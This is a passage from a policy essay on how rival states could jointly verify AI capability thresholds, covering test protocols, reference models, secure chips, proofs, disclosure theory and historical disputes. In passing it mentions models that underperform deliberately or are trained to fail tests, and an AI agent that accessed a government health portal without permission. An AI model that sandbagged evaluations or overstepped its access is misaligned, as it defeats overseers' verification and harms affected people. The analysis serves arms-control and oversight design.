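4. Teams from both states try to get the best performance out of the model, with equal time and computing budgets, and the higher score counts. A's engineers know the software, and B's have the stronger motive to find what A's overlooked. Each team works without the other seeing its prompts.

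5. The teams also test several reference models, whose abilities both states already know, without being told which model is which.

6. Only the agreed result leaves the room: "reached", "not reached" or "test invalid". The transcripts stay in a safe that neither side can open alone, in case of a later dispute.

7. Either state may demand one repeat, with newly drawn tasks and the other set of equipment.

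Step 3 need not require much equipment. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and makes ten attempts of 100 million tokens each. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the attempts need about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Sixteen H100 chips at 40% utilisation would take less than four days. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, so they would be slower in practice, but the hardware would still fit in a few racks that both sides could guard around the clock.

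Steps 4 and 6 conflict with what scientists would want. Full transcripts are the best protection against honest mistakes, but here only a handful of people would read them. Those people would also go home remembering much of what they had read. States accept that risk with other kinds of inspectors, but it is a reason to keep teams small and to use tasks that are dangerous only in simulation.

Repeating the test also changes the error rates, so the states must agree beforehand on how to combine the two results. If a single test finds a real capability 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, counting either positive result raises the chance of a false alarm to 19%. Requiring both results to be positive lowers it to 1%, but also lowers the chance of finding a real capability to 81%. These figures assume that the errors in the two tests are independent, which they won't be if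 the same people make the same mistake twice.

### Catching a dishonest measurer

The reference models in step 5 are there to test the testers. Suppose that someone flips a coin for each of five places in the line-up, to decide whether it goes to a model that has the capability or one that lacks it. A measurer who merely guesses has a one in two chance of being right about each, so the chance of getting all five right is

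$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3\%.$$

A measurer who reports "positive" every time does no better, because this succeeds only if all five places happen to go to capable models. Filling the places by coin flip matters because a measurer who knew that exactly three of the five models were capable could guess correctly one time in ten.

However, requiring a perfect score can fail honest measurers. A measurer who judges each model correctly 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time. With more reference models, the states can allow an occasional mistake and still detect a measurer who is guessing.

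| Reference models | Mistakes allowed | A guesser passes | An honest measurer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 8 | 1 | 3.5% | 81% |
| 12 | 2 | 1.9% | 89% |

Even five checks can greatly reduce distrust. In the earlier example, A thought there was a 50% chance that the measurer always reports "positive". If the measurer passes all five checks, that figure falls to about 5%. If A's own model then tests positive, A's estimate of the chance that it has the capability rises to 61%, compared with 30% without the checks.

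This works only if the measurer can't recognise the reference models. A dishonest measurer who recognises them will judge them correctly and lie about the model that matters. AI models are easy to recognise, since they have habits of style and sometimes give their own names. If A thinks there is even a 20% chance that a dishonest measurer could tell the models apart, passing the checks lowers its suspicion only to 28%, and a positive result leaves its estimate at 40%, below the trigger. The teams should therefore see the results of actions in the simulated network and as little of the models' prose as possible, although this makes elicitation harder. It would also help if the other state trained some of the reference models for the purpose, as variants that neither team had seen before.

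### Secure chips and mathematical proofs

Hardware could replace guards and locked rooms for some of these precautions. Certain processors contain a *secure enclave*, an area of memory designed to be unreadable even by the machine's owner. The processor can sign a statement of exactly which software is running there. In *Attestable Audits*, from 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge used this to run standard safety tests on a small open model. The developer's parameters and the auditor's questions go into the enclave, and only the score comes out, with a signature showing which model and test produced it. This is close to the British and Norwegian box, with software in place of the detector.

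Enclaves were designed mainly to protect a customer's data from a cloud company's staff or from hackers, not from a state that owns the building. In October 2025, researchers in the United States published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory, extracted secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors, and could then forge the signed statements, including those for Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a host state would have.

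Another problem is that most of the chip makers are American. In July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied installing any. Beijing would probably not accept an American chip's signature as proof about an American model, so a joint facility might need to run the same test on chips from both countries.

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method that doesn't require trusting any chip, A could show that a particular output came from the model with the agreed fingerprint, without revealing the parameters. These proofs take less computation than they used to, but still a great deal. In 2024, the system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The following year, zkGPT took under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller. Even if a proof for a frontier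 model took only one second per token, proving every step of a 100-million-token attack would take more than three years.

B could ask for proofs of a random sample of outputs instead. If A had substituted a weaker model for 1% of the outputs, 500 randomly chosen proofs would reveal it more than 99% of the time. Sampling makes proofs a plausible supplement within a few years. But proofs would not detect a model that was trained to fail, because its outputs would also have valid proofs.

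### Is it the strongest model?

Even a flawless protocol provides no evidence about models that A leaves out. The fingerprint shows that the tested file is the one A declared, but A may have a later checkpoint of that model or a better model on another server. Nuclear testing was easier to verify in this respect because seismometers on several continents can detect an explosion near the 150-kiloton limit, whether or not the host invites observers. The joint experiment therefore improved a method that each side could go on using alone.

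A joint test could still help B judge what a hidden model might be able to do, if A also disclosed how much computation went into the tested model. B could then check its estimate of what a given amount of computation now achieves, and apply the corrected estimate to the data centres it watches from outside. That would narrow the range of possible capabilities, but not by enough to reassure a frightened government. Some of the anxious people whom Qian describes wonder whether China has a secret advantage that tests don't capture, and a successful joint test of China's best declared model would do little to ease that worry. When Qian asked in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it would feel comfortable slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

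### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The two governments are a long way from such a test. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Washington therefore has a good reason to attend, but Beijing has a good reason to say little because it would be revealing those vulnerabilities.

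The first session took place in the United States in September as part of a round of trade consultations, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit a few days later, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November, alongside the planned channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The official texts already differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House claimed agreement on its new term, which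 the Chinese text avoids. The difference has no practical effect here, but two versions of the trigger in a treaty would cause a dispute as soon as a model came near it.

Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would report. Paul Triolo, the China specialist who raised the need for a threshold, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. In such reports, a state would volunteer small pieces of evidence against its own interest, which could give both sides some practice at believing each other.

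The clearest official reference to testing so far is Bessent's remark of 10 November about exchanging best practices. In the same speech, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times.

The meeting of Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November added little to this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". No written statement from the talks mentioned the understanding on military AI that Bessent described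 afterwards, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump's position is unclear. He told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he also rejected global regulation or "anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. On the same day, Fox News reported that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two statements are compatible if he wants each country to make its own rules. That position would allow the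 two countries to compare test methods, but would rule out foreign inspections triggered by a test score.

Meanwhile, relations on technology were getting worse. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that Bessent afterwards described a continued American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

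The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the US-China AI dialogue would take place on 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). By 4 December, no news report had confirmed that the session took place. On 24 November, the Chinese business outlet Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, in which Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

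### From exchanging methods to accepting results

Bessent's expectation concerns methods, which states can exchange without accepting any test results. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish *coordination*, in which states acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, from *collaboration*, in which they work on something jointly. Comparing best practices is coordination, while the tests of o1 by the British and American institutes were collaboration, though both governments remained free to ignore the findings. Under an adaptive standard, A would have to let inspectors in because of a test result, and no AI test between two governments has yet had such a consequence.

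The exchange is still worth having. Before American and Soviet scientists could measure each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, they had to agree on where to drill the hole and what to put in it. If engineers from rival states compared how they count cheating or set token budgets in AI tests, they would find some of their disagreements while nothing depended on them. The value of the exchange would depend heavily on who attends, because officials can swap documents about testing without anyone learning whether the other side's test works.

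An easy next step would be to test open-weight models together. American evaluators have already run DeepSeek's models, and Chinese laboratories can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Teams from both countries could test one model from each country on public cyber tasks, using the fingerprints, the unlabelled reference models and the single agreed result. Because the weights and tasks would be public, neither team would have much to hide. Whatever the scores, the two governments would learn whether their scientists could sign a joint account of the results, which American and Soviet scientists failed to do in 1959.

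## Evidence that is disputed or withheld

Even if scientists from both states sign the same account of a test, a government can still reject the result. Suppose a joint test finds that A's newest model can capture a defended network, so level 2 is due. A could raise four objections:

- **Accuracy:** the test gave the wrong answer, perhaps because the scorers counted a cheat as a success.
- **Relevance:** the answer is right, but a simulated office network isn't what the treaty was meant to cover.
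- **Attribution:** the system isn't A's. A foreign company built it from weights that a developer in A had published.
- **Motive:** B pushed for the test to get its inspectors into A's data centres.

Disputes about accuracy, relevance, attribution and motives each depend on different evidence. A repeat test may settle a dispute about accuracy, but relevance depends on what the states agreed when they signed, and attribution depends on records of who trained and ran the system. No test of a model can settle a dispute about B's motives. If A and B don't keep these disputes separate, a government that is losing one argument can switch to another.

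### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with fungal poisons. Hmong refugees from Laos had described a yellow liquid that fell like rain and left people vomiting blood. A University of Minnesota laboratory had found trichothecenes, which certain moulds produce, on leaves from an alleged attack in Cambodia.

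In January 1982, a scientist at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, examined a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials replied that the Soviets had added the pollen to lodge the poison in victims' lungs. But the pollen came from local plants, its composition varied between spots, and the grains were hollow, as though insects had digested them. In 1984, the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and two bee specialists in Thailand watched wild honeybees that flew almost too high to see cover an acre or more with yellow droppings that looked just like the samples.

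The yellow rain dispute involved all four kinds of objection. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) presents both sides of the case. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) adds declassified telegrams and laboratory results, though Meselson was a party to the dispute.

| Dispute | American case | Critics' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The Minnesota laboratory found the poisons in leaves, blood and urine | A US Army laboratory found none in 251 environmental samples, and British, French and Swedish laboratories found none either |
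| Relevance | Poison in a victim's blood is a sign of an attack | Mouldy food could have the same effect, and a 1987 US military report counted 24 positives among 146 people tested as controls |
| Attribution | Laos and Vietnam couldn't make the poisons, so the Soviets must have supplied them | Nobody recovered a single shell or rocket that contained them |
| Motive | Moscow wanted to try out a new weapon where it ran little risk | Washington wanted to embarrass Moscow and justify new chemical weapons of its own |

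The bees convincingly explain the yellow spots, since investigators in several countries examined at least 100 samples and found mainly pollen in every one. It is less certain that no chemical attacks took place. Tucker thought in 2001 that some unidentified chemical might have been involved, while Meselson and Robinson conclude that nothing stronger than riot-control agents was used.

### Why more data did not settle it

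Nobody could collect the original evidence again, so fresh samples could not settle the dispute. Laos and Vietnam refused to admit a group of United Nations experts, who reported in December 1982 that they could neither prove the charges nor dismiss them. When other laboratories failed to find the poisons, American officials replied that the poisons had decayed in storage. Tucker cites a US Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson reply that no experiment seems to show such decay under the conditions in which the laboratories kept their samples.

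Some new facts also fitted both theories. For example, reports of attacks fell sharply in 1983. The Reagan administration thought American pressure had made the Soviets stop, while its critics thought investigators had begun to question witnesses properly.

The US government also controlled much of the evidence against its own charge. From 1983 to 1986, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments checked refugees' stories in Thailand. One resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, and he told the team he had never seen one. In November 1985, the team informed Washington that the evidence about attacks on the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government didn't publish this finding, and Meselson and Robinson know of it only from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information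 Act. Meanwhile, officials told sceptics that there was compelling secret evidence they couldn't release.

Above all, neither government had committed beforehand to changing its position if a particular result was found, and Washington faced few consequences for maintaining the charge. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson note in *Yellow Rain* (1987) that the administration included the charge in the president's first report to Congress on Soviet treaty violations in 1984 and was still repeating it in 1987. The United States had not withdrawn it when Tucker wrote. Several other governments had investigated, but most said nothing, partly because they feared harming arms control.

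Unlike leaf and blood samples, a saved model doesn't decay. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. If A had to keep a sealed copy of every model it tested, together with the harness and transcripts, scientists could repeat a disputed test years later. The agreement would also have to require releasing negative findings to both states.

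### What silence means

A could also avoid a dispute by publishing nothing. Economists have studied how an audience should interpret such silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later. A seller with three apples would say "at least three", so buyers conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman whose customers can tell when he is withholding information. Because they assume the worst, he does best to reveal everything.

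Suppose state A wants to avoid inspections, so it wants rival state B to think its best model's capability is as low as possible. The model is equally likely to be at any of five capability levels, and A knows which one. If A stayed silent at every level, B would assume the average, 3, so A would gain by publishing its level if that level were 1 or 2. Silence would then imply an average of 4, so A would also publish a 3. That would leave 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so A would also publish a 4. A would gain nothing by publishing a 5, so B can take silence to mean level 5.

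In practice, people withhold a great deal. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) gives the examples of companies that keep back information relevant to their value, defendants who stay silent and politicians who won't release old tax returns, even though their audiences are suspicious. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for company managers, which is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any information. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) explains that someone with bad news can therefore pass as someone with no news. The model assumes that people with no information can't prove that they have none.

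Now suppose there is a 50% chance that A never ran the test. In equilibrium, A publishes a result of 1, 2 or 3 and stays silent at 4 or 5. B's estimate of the level after silence is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (0.2 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5)}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2.4}{0.7} \approx 3.4.$$

The first term in the numerator covers the case in which A ran no test, so its average level is still 3. The second covers a test with a result of 4 or 5. A would publish a result of 3, which is below 3.4, and hide a 4, which is above it. If the trigger is level 4, A's silence raises B's estimate of the chance that A has reached it only from 40% to 57%.

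| Chance that A never ran the test | Results A hides | B's estimate of the level after silence | Chance that A is at level 4 or 5 after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 and 5 | 3.1 | 43% |
| 50% | 4 and 5 | 3.4 | 57% |
| 10% | 5 | 4.3 | 79% |
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The treaty must therefore first require states to test their models, and then to report the results. If it only required reporting, A could comply by running no tests, or hide a bad result by claiming that it had run none. A's developers would also have a reason to avoid finding out what their models can do. If the treaty instead required a test every six months, A could no longer use ignorance as an excuse. A witness from B would confirm that each test took place, but wouldn't need to see the score.

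### Where the apple box misleads

Grossman's seller can prove that a box holds at least six apples by opening it and showing six. A would have to prove an upper limit on what its model can do, but capability tests provide only a lower bound. A low score may come from weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance, so B can't verify A's claim of low capability the way a buyer can verify the seller's count. Disclosure theory explains why A and B need compulsory, witnessed tests, but it gives them little reason to expect voluntary disclosure to be enough.

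Heavier penalties for silence may not help either. Dye's 2015 paper finds that, over a wide range of conditions, a seller who must pay larger damages for withholding information discloses less often. This seems to be partly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for something the seller hasn't described, which makes silence more profitable. The result may not carry over to a treaty, because B couldn't be compensated as easily for a rival's secret military advantage.

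### Iraq before 2003

Assuming the worst when a state withholds evidence can be disastrous if it has nothing to hide. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement, Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded its weapons programmes soon afterwards. Yet Iraqi officials kept acting as if they were hiding something, even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with inspectors in August 1995.

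Iraq couldn't prove how much it had destroyed because no inspector had watched, so inspectors had to treat gaps in the accounts as possible hidden weapons. In February 2003, Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors, told the Security Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, but warned against concluding that they existed. The American and British governments drew that conclusion anyway. Political scientists writing on the blog Duck of Minerva argue that the main American motive for the invasion in March was to stop a suspected nuclear programme, which would have shifted power towards Iraq.

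Grossman's seller gets a better price by opening a full box, but Iraq could expect no such reward for admitting more. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that further admissions made other states unlikely to lift their sanctions, while continued denial kept the sanctions in place. Iraq's leaders also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out their wishes. A could have the same problem if its government ordered full cooperation but a company's staff deleted embarrassing logs.

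An innocent state may have other reasons to refuse access. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. A government that expects this from inspectors will want to keep them out whether or not it is cheating.

How much a refusal should count therefore depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has crossed the trigger, and expects a state that has crossed it to refuse a test 90% of the time. If innocent states refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises B's estimate to 69%, as much as an honest positive test did in the earlier example. If they refuse 60% of the time, it raises the estimate only to 27%.

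### Late and partial disclosure of AI results

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out and at least ten weeks after the access.

A treaty that required developers to report incidents within, for example, 72 hours of discovering them would have shortened only the later part of that delay. For most of the summer, OpenAI had nothing to report because it didn't know what its agent had done. As with capability tests, a reporting requirement works only if developers are also required to look for incidents, for example by reviewing their agents' logs every week. The case also shows how hard attribution can be for outsiders, since the developer itself took weeks or months to learn what its system had done.

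Companies also publish impressive results from models that outsiders cannot examine. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors.

A rival's mathematicians could check the Lean proofs without access to the model, so the results are good evidence that the model can do difficult mathematics. But the manuscripts omit how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computation it used, and what else it can do. If A published only such successes, B would know that A had a strong unreleased model but not whether it had reached a cyber trigger.

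OpenAI published because it wanted to look capable, whereas the state in the five-level example wanted to look weak. Developers want to impress customers and investors, but their government may want to avoid inspectors. If B doesn't know which motive is stronger, it can't confidently interpret silence.

The agreement should therefore apply to a model from its first substantial internal use. If it applied only from release, a developer could put off the test by delaying the launch, while still using the model in its own research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace shows how much unreleased models can affect a measurement.

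### Good reasons to withhold

A state may have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, and if an agreement ignored them, states would often refuse to share evidence even when they were complying. For example, the transcript of a biology test might contain a workable method for making a pathogen. A and B could lock the transcript in the shared safe of the joint-test protocol and release only the verdict.

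Security flaws need to stay secret for a shorter time. If A's model finds a way into a widely used browser, publishing the attack at once would expose all of the browser's users, including people in B. Security researchers commonly give software makers about 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. A could give B a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report on the first day and the report itself after the repair. B could then check that A hadn't altered the report. A might still exploit the flaw during those 90 days, so the agreement should require A to notify the software maker at once.

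Evidence from intelligence sources is the hardest case because the accuser is the one withholding it. B may know from a spy that A has an undeclared model, and the spy could die if B explained how it knows. After the yellow rain dispute, however, A would have good reason to reject any charge based on evidence it can't see. A reasonable compromise would let B use secret intelligence to choose where to request an inspection or test, but never to trigger level 2 directly.

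### Rules for missing and disputed evidence

The simplest rule for missing evidence is to let test results expire. If each result were valid for six months, stricter checks would begin automatically when A failed to provide a new one, and B wouldn't have to prove that A was hiding anything. But B could exploit the rule by delaying the test, perhaps by rejecting every proposed set of tasks or sending its team late. Any delay that B causes should therefore extend the six months, and a neutral official would need to record when each side was ready.

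A harsher rule would treat a refusal as a positive result. This would remove any advantage A could gain by refusing a test it expected to fail, but it risks a false positive, as in Iraq. The rule is fair only if an innocent state can comply without losing important secrets. A should first be able to propose another way of answering the same question, such as moving the test to a different room, using a neutral team or narrowing the set of tasks. Its refusal would count as positive only if it rejected every reasonable alternative.

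Whistleblowers could reveal tests that a state never declared. The agreement could give them a secure way to reach inspectors, legal protection and, if necessary, asylum abroad. But A's promise not to punish someone who passed its secrets to B would be hard to believe, especially in a country without independent courts. Offers of asylum also encourage people to make up claims. Tucker notes that many Hmong refugees thought cooperating with American interviewers could help them reach a Western country. Later, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003, and he eventually admitted he had made it up. A whistleblower's report should therefore be enough to justify a test or a search of records, but not permanent inspectors.

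A fact-finding panel could keep scientific questions apart from political ones. Tucker draws a similar lesson from yellow rain, where the investigators had a political stake in the outcome, and recommends an independent mechanism insulated from political pressure. For AI, the panel could decide whether the test was accurate, whether it met the treaty's definition and whose system it concerned, but it should not rule on B's motives. If A has evidence that B rigged the test, the panel can consider that evidence when it judges the test's accuracy.

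However, experts can divide along national lines, as the seismologists did in 1959, and governments can abolish a panel they dislike. In November 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of an international investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, about three weeks after the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. A panel on AI should have a mandate and budget that last as long as the treaty. It would also need a neutral member with the deciding vote, chosen by A and B before any dispute arose.

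Repeating the test is the obvious way to settle a dispute about accuracy, but the states must limit the number of repeats, as the joint-test protocol does. Without a limit, B could keep demanding tests until one gave a false alarm. If a single negative result were enough to clear A, A could keep demanding tests until one came back negative.

### Provisional measures

While a panel works, A and B could apply temporary measures that expire after, say, 60 days. These should mainly preserve evidence. A would seal a copy of the disputed model and the relevant logs, which would burden A little and show B nothing new. Stopping A's training would be a much greater burden. If A had a seven-month lead, as Finke estimates for the United States, a two-month pause based on a mistake could erase more than a quarter of it.

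A could stall until the time limit ended the measures, so the panel might have the power to extend them once if A had caused the delay. Sending B's inspectors into A's data centres for 60 days would be a poor provisional measure, because B would keep what they had learned even if the alarm turned out to be false.

The strength of the evidence should match the severity of the response. Tucker suggests that evidence making a violation more likely than not may be enough to express concern or justify a more intrusive inspection, but that punishment requires evidence closer to the standard for a criminal conviction. His example is a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the United States destroyed with cruise missiles in August 1998. The only public evidence that the factory was involved in making nerve gas was a single soil sample, and no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result.

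In AI verification, a credible complaint could justify preserving a model, and a finding that a violation was more likely than not could justify a test or a visit to one site. Sanctions would need much stronger proof. An undisputed result from the agreed test would still trigger level 2 without any debate about probabilities.

### False alarms as a way in

B could abuse any rule that helps it investigate A. It could invent a whistleblower, leak a misleading test result or make repeated complaints to try to get its people into A's data centres. Even an honest government might be tempted to exaggerate. Critics accused the Reagan administration of fabricating the yellow rain charges, although several of the analysts involved still believed the charges two decades later.

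Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote if the request is frivolous or abusive, and can consider making a state that abuses the right pay some of the costs. In the treaty's first quarter-century, no member requested a challenge inspection, so excessive caution may be as much of a risk as abuse.

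With only two parties, a three-quarters vote wouldn't work, but A and B could each have a quota of perhaps two challenges a year. B would then have a reason to save its challenges for serious suspicions. The quota would have to be large enough that B could make an honest mistake and still have a challenge left.

The two-level example has another safeguard against false alarms, because a trigger in either state moves both to level 2. If B raised a false alarm, it would have to admit A's inspectors to its own data centres. This would deter a state with valuable secrets, but not one so far behind that it would learn more than it revealed. With such a rival, A might insist that any challenge begin with a joint test instead of a visit to A's data centres.
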